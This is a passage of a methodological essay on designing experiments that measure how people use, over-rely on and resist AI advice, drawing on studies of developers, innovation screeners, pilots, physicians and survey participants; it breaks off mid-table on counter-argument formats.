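Some people will not join a study if they might have to work without AI. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, had this problem when it tried to measure how much AI speeds up experienced software developers. The developers described each task before starting it, and METR then randomly decided whether they could use AI on it. In METR's first study, from early 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%).

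METR began a second study in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers who returned from the first study took 18% less time with AI (from 38% less to 9% more), and the new recruits took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks they probably understate the time saved. More developers than before declined to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. Lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably also discouraged people from taking part.

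The comparison stays fair when developers decline to take part or withhold tasks, because they make both choices before the random assignment. The result is still valid for the remaining tasks, but those are the tasks on which AI helps least. Some developers also left tasks unfinished after METR had assigned those tasks to be done without AI, and one developer finished none of them. This is more damaging because the tasks completed with AI and without it are no longer of the same kind.

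METR is considering several changes. Giving everyone the same fixed tasks would stop developers from choosing which ones to submit. Shorter sessions with higher pay might persuade more people to accept the conditions. Assigning each developer to work either always with AI or always without it would also make developers less selective about the tasks they submit. But even more developers might refuse to take part, and the study would need more people to detect the same effect.

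Most experiments on judgment use fixed cases, so participants can't hold back the ones they would rather give to an AI. Refusal to take part is harder to avoid. Researchers can explain both conditions before anyone enrols, accept only people who agree to be assigned to either, and report how many declined. If the keenest AI users decline, the study can't show how well they would judge without AI, even though they may matter most to an employer.

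### What participants in the AI-assisted condition see

AI advice can be a bare answer, an answer with a confidence level, an answer with an explanation, or an open conversation. The form changes how often people follow the advice. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, tested two of these forms in a competition for health projects run by MIT Solve, which connects social entrepreneurs with funding. They drew 48 entries at random from 531 submissions, and 228 screeners decided whether each entry should advance to the next round. Of the screeners, 72 were staff, judges or others connected with MIT Solve, and most of the rest were students.

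In one condition, screeners worked without a recommendation. In another, they saw whether GPT-4 would pass or fail the entry on each of five criteria. In the third, they also saw GPT-4's written reasons. Each screener worked in two of the three conditions and had 2.5 minutes per entry. Decision times did not differ between conditions.

Screeners' decisions matched GPT-4's 54% of the time when they couldn't see its recommendation, 73% when they could and 75% when they also saw its reasons. The reasons had little effect overall because their effect was concentrated in subjective criteria, such as whether the entry was good enough to deserve a reviewer's time. They made no significant difference on factual criteria, such as whether the project had a prototype. When GPT-4 recommended failing an entry on subjective grounds, 24% of screeners without its advice failed it, compared with 44% of those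 who saw only the recommendation and 56% of those who also saw the reasons.

Following the advice more often did not produce better decisions. The competition had no ground truth, so the researchers used quality ratings from outside judges. Screeners who saw the bare recommendation chose better entries than either other group. The researchers have since published different accounts of the group that saw reasons. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025) reports that this group did better than people without advice. The newest version, which Wright (2026) quotes in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, reports that only the bare recommendation improved decisions and that the reasons led screeners to reject more good entries. In all three versions, adding reasons to the recommendation did not improve quality.

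*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about explanations that language models write for the output of other AI systems. These explanations score well for plausibility and coherence, but they do not help with the decision, and people use them as a reason to trust the AI.

In a study of counter-arguments, the form of the AI's ordinary advice partly determines the result. If written reasons make people follow the AI more often, a counter-argument has to offset more reliance on the AI than it would after a bare recommendation. Researchers should give participants the form of advice that the intended users would get. If a hospital's system displays a diagnosis and a paragraph of reasons, the AI-assisted condition should display both.

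In the innovation experiment, screeners in every condition could open an AI-written summary of the entry, even in the condition the researchers call human-only. The experiment therefore measured the effect of AI recommendations on people who may already have read an AI summary. GPT-4's strictness was also partly the researchers' choice. They made it fail any entry to which it gave less than 75% on at least one criterion, because the organisers wanted to reject more than half of the submissions. GPT-4 passed 42% of entries and unadvised screeners passed 68%, so a lower threshold would have left less disagreement to study.

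Lane and colleagues warn that GPT-4's confidence percentages were not true probabilities. Before showing such percentages to participants, researchers should test whether, for example, answers the AI gives with 80% confidence are correct about 80% of the time. If they aren't, a participant who trusts the display will make mistakes that researchers might blame on poor judgment.

### Whether participants have to consult the AI

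An experiment can show participants the AI's advice automatically or let them choose whether to ask for it, as people often do in ordinary work. If asking is optional, researchers should compare everyone who had access to the AI with everyone who did not. Comparing those who asked with those who didn't would be misleading, because people tend to ask when they are unsure.

IBM's *Why wrong AI advice makes people more certain* describes experiments by Valerio Capraro and colleagues that tested both optional and automatically displayed AI advice. Participants answered questions about small visual details in films and could decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that their AI almost always got wrong. In the first experiment, people without AI declined 36% of the questions, and people who could consult it declined 6%. When a later experiment displayed the advice automatically, participants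 were again much less willing to decline. Across the experiments, people were right on 27.5% of questions without AI and 9.2% with access to it. These figures show how strongly people follow wrong advice, but not whether AI helps overall. A study that forced everyone to answer could not have detected the fall in refusals.

Participants may skip explanations that are optional. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, participants acted as loan officers with an AI that predicted who would default. When their bonuses depended on repayment, they looked at the predictions but avoided the explanations, some of which revealed that the AI penalized women or non-white borrowers. A study with an optional "why?" button may find that explanations have no effect simply because few people press it. Researchers should record who opens each explanation. To measure the effect of reading an explanation, they have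 to show it to everyone in that condition.

Open conversation is closest to how people use chatbots, but it gives every participant different advice. It also makes the AI-alone score less certain. GPT-4 can give different answers to the same prompt, so the management trial ran it five times on each of the five cases. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between GPT-4 alone and physicians with GPT-4 still extended from about 7 points in favour of the physicians to 9 points in favour of GPT-4 alone.

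### Keeping the AI the same

The AI should not change during the study. The management trial lasted from November 2023 to April 2024 and used ChatGPT, which its developer can update at any time. If an update arrives halfway through, early and late participants receive different advice, and the AI-alone score may not reflect the version either group used. Random assignment spreads such a change across the conditions if they all run at the same time, but not if the unaided condition runs first and the AI-assisted one later.

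For bare answers and written reasons, the safest method is to generate the advice once, store it and show everyone the same text. The AI-alone score is then exactly the score of the stored advice. For a live conversation, researchers should request a dated version of the model through the developer's programming interface, keep the instructions and settings fixed, save every transcript and rerun a few test prompts each week. The model will be out of date when the results appear, so the report should give its exact name to let readers judge how much that matters.

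### Advice before or after the first answer

Researchers also have to decide when the advice appears. In a concurrent protocol, participants see the case and the advice together and answer once. In a sequential protocol, such as the usual judge-advisor procedure, they answer, see the advice, and then give a final answer. Only the sequential protocol records an initial answer, which researchers need to tell whether participants relied on the advice or already agreed with it.

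In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues compared the two orders with 70 clinicians and the cases from Goh and colleagues' diagnosis trial. The AI was a version of GPT-4 with special instructions. In one group, 27 clinicians saw the AI's analysis before giving their own, which is close to a concurrent protocol. In the other, 43 clinicians gave their own analysis first. The AI then showed both groups where it and the clinician agreed and disagreed, and criticized each diagnosis.

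Clinicians who saw the AI first scored 85% and those who saw it second scored 82%. The adjusted difference was 3.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), and the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about 10 points. On the final diagnosis and the next steps, which matter most to a patient, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16). This is some evidence that answering before seeing the AI makes people hold on to worse ideas, but the overall difference was uncertain and the researchers call the trial exploratory.

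The AI's behaviour is another possible explanation. In a sample of 29 cases from each group, the AI's supposedly independent list contained all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses in 3% of cases when the AI went first and 48% when it went second. The AI apparently repeated much of the clinician's answer after reading it, so clinicians in the second group received less independent advice. Six clinicians in that group also did not follow the instructions, for example by pasting in the case without their own answers. Researchers can avoid both problems by generating the advice in advance, so that the AI never sees what the participant wrote.

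The trial's unaided score of 75% also has a weakness. Every clinician was in one of the two AI groups, so the score comes from the first answers of the group that saw the AI second. Those clinicians knew help was coming and may have tried less hard than people who had to rely on themselves. Some of their improvement from 75% to 82% could also have come from a second look at the case. A separate unaided group would not be expecting help, and letting that group revise its answers without advice would measure how much a second look improves them.

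Order also matters outside medicine. Wang and colleagues showed 278 people descriptions of four products, followed by an AI summary of customer reviews and some of the reviews themselves, in either order. Participants rated each product at every stage. The AI summary influenced them more when they saw it before the reviews, while the reviews had about the same influence in either position. Product ratings have no correct answer, so the experiment does not show which order leads to better decisions.

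### The effect of asking for a first answer

Researchers like the sequential protocol because it makes reliance measurable. But having to commit to an answer first also makes people think before they can accept the advice. An interface step that does this is called cognitive forcing. Screeners in the innovation experiment proposed it as a safeguard when Lane and colleagues interviewed them afterwards. An AI-assisted condition that asks for a first answer therefore already contains a safeguard, and it represents ordinary use of AI only if people ordinarily work that way.

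An invented example shows how this can mislead:

| Group | Correct final answers |
|---|---|
| Unaided, one answer | 60% |
| Unaided, with a chance to revise | 62% |
| AI-assisted, concurrent | 66% |
| AI-assisted, sequential | 70% |
| Counter-argued, sequential | 72% |

If the researchers had run only the sequential groups, they would have found that the counter-argument adds 2 points and might have concluded that it is hardly worth the trouble. The whole procedure adds 6 points compared with showing people the advice beside the case, as they would see it at work. Asking for a first answer accounts for 4 of these points, so the hospital could get most of the benefit without writing any counter-arguments. If the researchers had compared the sequential counter-argued group only with the concurrent one, they would have credited all 6 points to the counter-argument.

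A first answer may also have the opposite effect, making people reject good advice because they tend to give their own opinions too much weight. The results on final diagnoses in Everett and colleagues' trial tentatively support this. The concurrent group would then score higher than the sequential one, and the study would understate how much ordinary AI advice helps.

The most direct remedy is to include both AI-assisted groups. The concurrent group shows the effect of ordinary advice, and the sequential group shows when people change their minds. The difference between their final scores is the effect of asking people for their own answer before showing them the AI's. The extra group makes the study larger, but it needs no new materials.

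A less demanding remedy is to ask participants for a first answer on only a random subset of cases. But committing to an answer on one case may make them approach the next one more carefully, even if they aren't asked for a first answer on it.

Researchers can also use the unaided group to estimate what people in the concurrent group would have answered without advice. Lane and colleagues used this comparison to show that the bare recommendation raised agreement with GPT-4 by 19 points, even though nobody gave a first answer. Researchers can measure over-reliance the same way. If 20% of unaided participants choose a particular wrong answer and 45% do so when the AI recommends it, the advice accounts for 25 points. The method can't identify which people changed their minds, and it misses changes in opposite directions that cancel out.

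The type of counter-argument limits the choice of protocol. An argument against the AI's answer can appear beside the advice, so the whole study can use a concurrent protocol. But for an argument against the participant's own answer, participants must answer once before they see it. The AI-assisted comparison group should then give a first answer too, and the study also needs a concurrent group to show how people decide when nobody asks them to commit to an answer first.

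## Testing whether people follow wrong advice

Researchers can measure over-reliance in an AI-assisted condition only on cases where the advice is wrong. If the AI is right 95% of the time, a participant who works through 20 cases will see about one mistake, which is too few to measure over-reliance well. Researchers therefore often insert wrong advice, as psychologists were already doing in flight simulators in the 1990s.

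### Missed alarms in a simulated cockpit

Airlines had automated much of the cockpit to reduce human error. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka suspected that automation also created new errors, and they called the tendency behind them automation bias. Their studies separately counted errors of omission, in which people missed problems, and errors of commission, in which people followed wrong instructions.

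*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment with 80 students and a proper control group. Each student flew eight simulated flights of about eight minutes. They had to follow a moving target with a joystick and press a button whenever the plane passed a marker on a map or a gauge entered its red zone. Half of the students also had an automated monitor that announced these events and what to press. Skitka warned them that the monitor could make mistakes but the map and gauges were always right.

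The flights contained 100 events, and the monitor failed to announce six of them. Students with the monitor missed 2.44 of these six on average, and students without it missed 0.18. Both groups faced the same events, so Skitka could rule out the explanation that the students were busy or bored. The monitor still helped overall, as students with it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for students without it.

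The monitor also gave six false instructions, and students followed 3.92 of them on average. Skitka had no control group for this figure because she considered errors of commission possible only when there is a monitor to obey. That is nearly true of pressing buttons, since few people would respond to a gauge that is clearly in the safe zone. But unaided doctors sometimes make the same wrong diagnosis that the AI would have suggested, so a study of diagnosis has to count how often this happens.

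On average, the students estimated that the monitor announced 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%. Researchers therefore can't assume that people who follow wrong advice overrated the machine.

Mosier, Skitka and Heers ran a similar study with professional pilots. Making pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect, although those who said they felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. When explaining their decisions, the pilots were also likely to remember seeing warning signs that they expected but that had not appeared. Recording what participants open and look at is therefore safer than asking them afterwards whether they checked.

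### Harm done and help lost

Qazi and colleagues applied the method to chatbots in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. In the summer of 2025, they gave 44 physicians in Pakistan 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had taken a 20-hour course on using language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. The physicians could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o) as well as their usual resources. For half of the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

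Physicians who received ChatGPT recommendations containing errors scored 73.3%, and those who received error-free recommendations scored 84.9%. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). These scores average all six cases, but the advice differed on only three. If the errors had no effect on the other three, the raw difference of 11.6 points would be about 23 points on the cases with wrong advice. The effect on physicians who read the wrong advice was probably even larger, because only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research.

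The trial shows convincingly that wrong advice leads to worse diagnoses than right advice, even among trained physicians. It doesn't show that wrong advice leads to worse diagnoses than no advice. The difference between the two groups has two parts:

score with right advice − score with wrong advice = (right advice − unaided) + (unaided − wrong advice).

The first bracket is the help that physicians lose when the advice is wrong, and the second is the harm that the wrong advice does. Suppose that on the three altered cases physicians scored 85% with right advice and 62% with wrong advice. If they would have scored 62% without advice, the wrong advice did no harm, and they only missed the help that right advice would have given. If they would have scored 80%, the wrong advice lowered their score by 18 points. Qazi and colleagues had no unaided group, so either could be true. The 74% that physicians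 scored without GPT-4 in Goh and colleagues' diagnosis trial is not a valid substitute, because both the physicians and the cases were different.

The best-known figures on radiologists have the same limitation. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. Inexperienced readers gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. These large differences combine the harm done by wrong suggestions with the loss of help from right ones.

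Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, included the missing group. In three preregistered experiments, 1,372 participants answered questions designed to tempt people into a quick wrong answer. In the best-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Some participants could ask a chatbot built into the survey. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give and briefly explain either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random for each question.

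In the first experiment, 121 people without the chatbot answered 45.8% of questions correctly. The 238 people who had it answered 71.0% correctly when its answer was right and 31.5% when its answer was wrong. Right advice raised accuracy by 25 percentage points and wrong advice lowered it by 14 (the paper's summary rounds this to 15). If Shaw and Nave had compared only right with wrong advice, they would have found a difference of almost 40 points, and a reader could have mistaken all of it for harm from wrong advice, when nearly two thirds of it was the benefit of right advice.

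The 14-point loss is also an average that includes many questions on which participants never saw the wrong answer, because they opened the chatbot only about half of the time. When they opened it and it was wrong, they followed it in 80% of cases. If the chatbot had no effect when participants didn't open it, the loss on the questions where they consulted it was about 27 points (14.3 divided by 0.528, the share of wrong-answer questions on which they consulted it).

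Wrong AI advice can harm the judgment of professionals as well as that of students and online workers answering trick questions. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, cites a simulated diagnostic study in which wrong AI recommendations made 223 healthcare professionals significantly less accurate than they were without AI.

### The same mistake from a person

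Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that wrong information misleads people whoever supplies it, a possibility that comparison with an unaided group can't rule out. A physician who reads a confident but mistaken note from a colleague may also make a worse diagnosis. If wrong advice from a colleague has the same effect as wrong advice from an AI, the experiment has shown only that bad advice leads to worse decisions, and calling the result automation bias adds nothing. The objection applies even to Skitka's experiment, because a human lookout who called out 94 of 100 events might have made the students just as inattentive.

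Answering the objection requires another control, in which participants receive the same wrong advice, worded identically, but believe it comes from a person. They should also receive the same information about how accurate the advisor is. If 45% of participants follow the wrong advice when it is labeled as AI and 35% do when it is labeled as human, the label accounts for 10 percentage points.

Researchers should label right advice both ways too, not just wrong advice. If people follow advice more often when it is labelled as coming from an AI, whether it is right or wrong, they are simply giving the AI more weight, which may be sensible if the AI is usually right. Automation bias in the strict sense also requires that they check the advice less than they should, which the label comparison alone can't show.

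In *Do as AI say*, Gaube and colleagues ran this kind of experiment with physicians reading X-rays. According to *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), people wrote all of the advice, and the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Radiologists performed about 40% better with accurate advice than with inaccurate advice, and physicians from internal and emergency medicine about 38% better. The label made no significant difference to either group, which supports the objection, although the difference came fairly close to significance among the non-radiologists (p = 0.08).

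*Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, a follow-up with the same materials, gave physicians only correct advice. In contrast to the earlier study, it found that physicians were more accurate when they thought the advice came from an AI. The researchers suggest that physicians in the earlier study may have become more critical of the AI after seeing it make mistakes, because people forgive a machine less readily than a person. Because the follow-up included no wrong advice, it can't show whether the AI label would also have led physicians to follow more errors.

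Changing only the label leaves out the possibility that chatbots argue for a wrong answer better than most people can. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) compared human and AI advisors who used their own words. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions on science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them by text message with an advisor and answered again. The advisor was either another participant or OpenAI's GPT-5, and the researchers told both kinds of advisor which answer to argue for.

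Participants ended up choosing the AI advisor's answer 83% of the time and the human advisor's 65%. On the last question, where the advisor always disagreed with the participant's first answer, human advisors arguing for a wrong answer succeeded 33% of the time and GPT-5 63%. The instructions mentioned only "an advisor", but 94% of participants who had talked to GPT-5 recognized it as an AI afterwards.

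The source and the advice changed together, so this result doesn't refute Zwaan and her colleagues. GPT-5's messages were about four times as long as the human ones and used much more mathematics. The human advisors were also ordinary participants who had often got the question wrong, so a knowledgeable colleague might have done much better. The experiment still shows that replacing an ordinary person with a chatbot can make wrong advice more persuasive. For a hospital deciding whether to install a chatbot, that may matter more than whether the label or the arguments made the advice more persuasive.

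### Whether people learn that an advisor is unreliable

Jones and colleagues also tested whether people stop following an advisor that keeps making mistakes. In their third experiment, 420 students each had four exchanges with an AI advisor that was right every time or wrong every time. Half of the students learned the correct answer after each exchange. The fifth question was the one that the student had originally answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average. The advisor always recommended the wrong answer to this question. Some students had a conversation with the advisor, and others saw only a one-line hint stating its answer. The table gives the percentage who switched to the wrong answer.

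| | Advisor had always been right | Advisor had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| Hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| Hint, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

Students who received feedback learned to distrust the bad advisor, but students without feedback did not, and the difference between 38% and 48% could easily be chance. The researchers had no group that answered again without advice, so they estimated how many students would have switched anyway. They assumed that a student with confidence c in the first answer switches by chance with probability (1 − c)/2, which is zero for someone who is certain and one half for someone who is guessing. The estimate for this question was about 3%, so chance accounts for very little of the switching in conversations without feedback.

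Participants' trust in the advisor was high from the start. In the first two experiments, which ended with a question the participant was unsure about, an advisor that had been wrong all four times persuaded 61% of people who received feedback and 89% of those who did not. Researchers should therefore give feedback only if the people they want to learn about would normally get it. An emergency physician may never hear how a patient's illness turned out, so an experiment that reveals the answer after every case would make that physician seem more careful than they usually are.

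Feedback can also raise accuracy without making people any better at handling advice. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, half of the 450 participants earned a bonus for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42% of the wrong answers they saw from the chatbot, compared with 20% in the other group. Every participant also answered one of the seven questions without the chatbot, so the effect on unaided accuracy is visible too:

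| Correct answers | No bonus or feedback | Bonus and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| AI available and right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| AI available and wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |

With bonuses and feedback, accuracy was 15 points higher when the advice was wrong and 22 points higher on the question without AI. Compared with unaided accuracy, wrong advice lowered accuracy by 12 points in the ordinary group and by 19 in the group with bonuses and feedback. That increase may well be chance, because each person answered only one question unaided, but there is no sign that bonuses and feedback reduced the harm. They seem to have made people better at the questions in general. Without the unaided question, the 15-point gain would have looked like protection against wrong advice. Shaw and Nave introduced the bonus and the feedback together, so their separate effects are unknown.

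### A warning that identifies the errors

Qazi and colleagues also ran the trial reported in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, in which a traffic-light warning raised physicians' scores by 7.6 points (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). They describe the warning as a nudge that helps physicians match their scrutiny to the accuracy of the advice.

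However, the traffic light did more than encourage scrutiny, because its colour came from the average rating that three other language models gave the recommendation. If those models usually recognized the errors, a red light marked a recommendation that was probably wrong. Physicians could then improve by ignoring every recommendation with a red light, without examining any of them. The trial shows that physicians made some use of a second opinion from other AI systems, which is a useful result for a hospital that could install one, but it can't show whether they thought harder about the advice.

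*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) distinguishes between whether people suspect that an answer is wrong, whether they check it, and whether they rely on it. Most of the studies it reviews measured only reliance and inferred suspicion and checking from it. The traffic light could have changed reliance directly.

Evidence on warnings that don't identify the errors makes this explanation more plausible. In another of Skitka's experiments, half of the participants saw the word "Verify" with every instruction from the automated monitor, and they made about as many errors as the other half. Blanchard and colleagues cite a study in which the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how often medical students took its diagnostic advice. Blanchard and colleagues consider descriptions of where an AI tends to fail more promising,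 though the evidence is limited.

A better test would add a group that sees an amber light on every recommendation. This light would warn physicians without showing which answers are wrong, so any improvement over no light would come from greater caution. Any further improvement with the real lights would come from the information in them. Researchers should also record how long physicians spend on each case and which references they open. Physicians should check more where the light is red if the lights increase scrutiny, but they may reject the advice without checking anything if they only obey the lights.

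### Natural errors and seeded errors

An experiment can use errors that the AI makes by itself or seeded errors, which researchers insert on purpose. Natural errors show what would happen with the real system, but they tend to occur on difficult cases. If participants do badly when the AI is wrong, they may have been misled, or the case may have been hard for everyone. Researchers can tell these explanations apart by having an unaided group work on the same cases. With seeded errors, they can also choose at random which cases have wrong advice, as Shaw and Nave did. In Qazi and colleagues' first trial, according to its registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), both groups received the same six cases, so case difficulty can't explain the difference between the groups.

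Seeded errors also change the AI-alone score. If researchers make half of an accurate system's recommendations wrong, the stored advice is right at most half the time. People may easily outperform this advice, but that isn't evidence that they would outperform the system itself. Seeding is suited to measuring how people respond to wrong advice, but how much a particular system helps is better measured with its natural errors.

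#### How many errors to include

Qazi and colleagues made about half of the advice wrong, as did Shaw and Nave. Dratsch and colleagues made 12 of the last 40 suggestions wrong, and Skitka's monitor failed on 12 of 100 events. A high share of wrong advice gives more data per participant on how people respond to it, but it also affects the overall score and can determine whether the AI seems to help or harm. Researchers should therefore report results for right and wrong advice separately.

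The share of wrong advice may also change how people behave, because participants who notice many mistakes will probably trust the system less than they would if it were nearly always right. Jones and colleagues' results suggest that this mainly happens when participants receive feedback. But their questions were hard for the participants, and an experienced radiologist could notice errors without feedback. If funds allow, researchers can vary the share between groups. Otherwise, they can keep it low and recruit more people.

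#### How plausible to make them

The error in the advice needs to be plausible enough to mislead someone, but not so subtle that it may mislead even people who checked as carefully as anyone could expect. Shaw and Nave used the wrong answers that people tend to give without thinking, which are plausible. But more than half of the answers people gave without AI were already wrong, and wrong advice can't make those worse, so this choice limits how much harm the experiment can detect.

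Seeded errors can usefully be drawn from wrong answers the model has given on similar cases. Experts can rate their plausibility, and a pilot without AI will show how often people choose each one unprompted. The explanation attached to the error needs the same care, especially if participants are not experts. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study of nearly 800 people using an AI tool for skin conditions, in which persuasive explanations made laypeople more likely to trust the tool whether it was right or wrong. The effect was much weaker among people with clinical training.

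In a live conversation, the AI may abandon the wrong answer it was assigned, so the participant does not receive the wrong advice the researchers intended. Jones and colleagues asked when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day reaches half of its day-10 size. The right answer is day 9, but the model sometimes had to argue for day 5, and it conceded the right answer in 54% of those conversations. Across the experiments, the models conceded in 8% of conversations where they had to defend a false answer, and almost never when the answer was true. Fixed text avoids this problem. For live conversations, researchers should test every question beforehand and search the transcripts for concessions, but keep those conversations in the main analysis. The model may have conceded because the participant argued well, so excluding those participants could make people look more gullible than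 they are.

#### Where to put them

The order of correct and wrong suggestions could matter because people may trust an advisor less after catching a mistake. Dratsch and colleagues made the first ten suggestions correct to establish the system's credibility. That is reasonable for studying an AI that radiologists already trust, but less so for one they are using for the first time.

Evidence is mixed on whether the order of right and wrong suggestions matters. *Should artificial intelligence be used in conjunction with Neuroimaging*, a review on diagnosing Alzheimer's disease, cites a study in which the order did not affect whether physicians accepted later suggestions. Jones and colleagues found that previous mistakes reduced trust when participants received feedback. Unless order is part of the question, researchers should randomize it for each participant. They can also analyse each person's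 first wrong recommendation separately, since the person could not have caught the AI in an earlier error.

#### What to tell participants

Seeding errors usually involves some deception, and participants have to agree to take part without knowing what it is. Jones and colleagues told participants in the consent form that the study required some deception and that they would get a full explanation at the end. They also warned in the instructions that the advisor might not always be correct. Such warnings can change the result. When Skitka taught participants about errors of omission and commission before they started, they followed 2.59 of six false instructions on average, compared with 3.84 after the normal training. Telling people only that they had to verify the instructions made no significant difference. Every group that sees advice should therefore receive the same warning, and it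 should be no more specific than the one users of the real system would get.

Afterwards, researchers should tell participants which advice was wrong, why it was wrong and what the right answers were. Jones and colleagues gave each person a list of all the questions they had answered, with the correct answers. A physician who leaves believing a false statement about a drug or a disease could act on it with a patient. Before revealing anything, researchers should ask whether participants suspected that some of the advice was deliberately false. If many did, the experiment may have measured how people respond to a test rather than to an AI.

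## Building the counter-argued condition

A required counter-argument is one possible defence against wrong advice. Psychologists tested the idea long before people took advice from AI, and found that some versions work and others make judgment worse.

### The psychology of considering the opposite

People are often too sure of their answers. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Reasons for Confidence*, cite earlier studies in which answers that people called certain were wrong about 20% of the time. They suspected that people look for evidence supporting the answer they have chosen and neglect other evidence. To test this, they asked 200 volunteers two-choice questions, such as whether the Sabines were part of ancient India or ancient Rome, and had them give the probability that each answer was right. The volunteers answered 35 questions this way, then 30 more with an added step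 for some groups. Before giving each probability, one group wrote a reason supporting the chosen answer, another wrote a reason against it, and another wrote one of each.

Writing a reason against the answer brought confidence closer to accuracy. Writing a supporting reason had no effect, probably because people think of those anyway. Writing one of each did not help significantly either, and the opposing reasons in that group often only qualified the supporting ones. Both of these tasks also took extra effort, which suggests that effort alone does not explain the improvement, although people did find a single opposing reason the hardest to produce.

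But the share of correct answers barely changed, so the exercise mainly improved people's sense of how much they knew. It also does not always work with professionals. In *Insightful or Wishful* (2010), lawyers predicted whether they would achieve their goals in a case, and those who had to think of reasons they might fail were no better calibrated than the others.

In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) found that getting people to consider the opposite reduced bias more than telling them to be as fair and unbiased as possible. They found this in two experiments, one on how people judge new evidence about social issues and one on how they test their impressions of someone's personality. A notice asking doctors to "think critically" about AI advice is therefore a poor substitute for an argument against that advice.

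Asking for counter-arguments also reduces anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to end up close to a number they have just considered. In *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*, Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000) had an experimenter take a ten-year-old Opel to 60 German car mechanics and dealers. He told some that he thought it should sell for 2,800 marks and others that it should sell for 5,000, then asked what it was worth. Before answering, half of the experts had to say what argued against his figure. The average estimates after the high and low figures differed by 1,043 marks among experts who weren't asked for counter-arguments and by 347 marks among those who were.

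Arguments can also move people away from a good answer. In the same researchers' second study, 31 students estimated the chances of two political events after considering an anchor of 20% or 80%. Students who listed three arguments for an event gave higher estimates than those who listed three against it, whichever anchor they had seen. Mussweiler and colleagues acknowledge that considering the opposite can distort an accurate judgment.

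Asking for too many arguments can backfire. Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002), in *When Debiasing Backfires*, gave 79 students an account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Students who did not know who had won gave the eventual winner a 48% chance on average. Students who knew the winner, and were asked what they would have estimated without knowing, showed hindsight bias by giving 58%. Those who first listed two ways the other side could have won gave 54%, not significantly different from either figure. But those who had to list ten gave 68%. They found the task hard and apparently concluded that the other side had few ways to win. In *Debiasing the hindsight bias*, listing 12 thoughts also increased the bias, except when participants blamed the difficulty on their own lack of knowledge. Researchers who want participants to write objections should therefore ask for one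 or two.

#### Sincere and assigned dissent

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues tested whether an objection works as well when the person raising it is only playing a role. *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018) describes their experiments. Participants in groups of four discussed by computer how much compensation an injured person should get. They all favoured a low sum, and the messages they saw from the others were scripted. In some groups, one member argued for a high sum, either from conviction or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate, using identical arguments in both cases. Participants who faced sincere dissent later listed thoughts on both sides of the question, while those who faced a devil's advocate listed more thoughts in favour of their own position.

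In a second experiment, participants who faced sincere dissent proposed more solutions to a management problem, and more creative ones. A devil's advocate did not have this effect, even when everyone knew that the advocate believed the argument. In a study of 201 employees and managers, Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey found that real disagreement within a group did more than devil's advocacy to prevent a one-sided search for information.

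Devil's advocacy may still improve judgment. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) cite Charles Schwenk's 1990 summary of the research, which found that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgments than those who were not. Valacich and Schwenk likewise write in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects* that groups using devil's advocacy had outperformed groups that relied on expert advice alone. These findings are compatible with Nemeth's, because she mainly asked whether assigned dissent is as good as sincere dissent. Her experiments also measured thoughts and proposals, not whether people reached a correct answer.

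An AI instructed to object to everything is a devil's advocate, and participants who know this may dismiss its objections. An AI that objects only when its own answer differs is closer to a sincere dissenter, but that design has a serious drawback, described below.

### Whose answer to argue against

The counter-argument can oppose the AI's answer or the participant's, or the participant can read an argument for each side. For the woman with the blind, painful eye and the masses in her liver, the correct diagnosis is uveal melanoma, and the AI has suggested metastatic carcinoma. Suppose the radiologist's first answer was lymphoma. The wording below is invented.

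| Form | What the radiologist reads |
|---|---|
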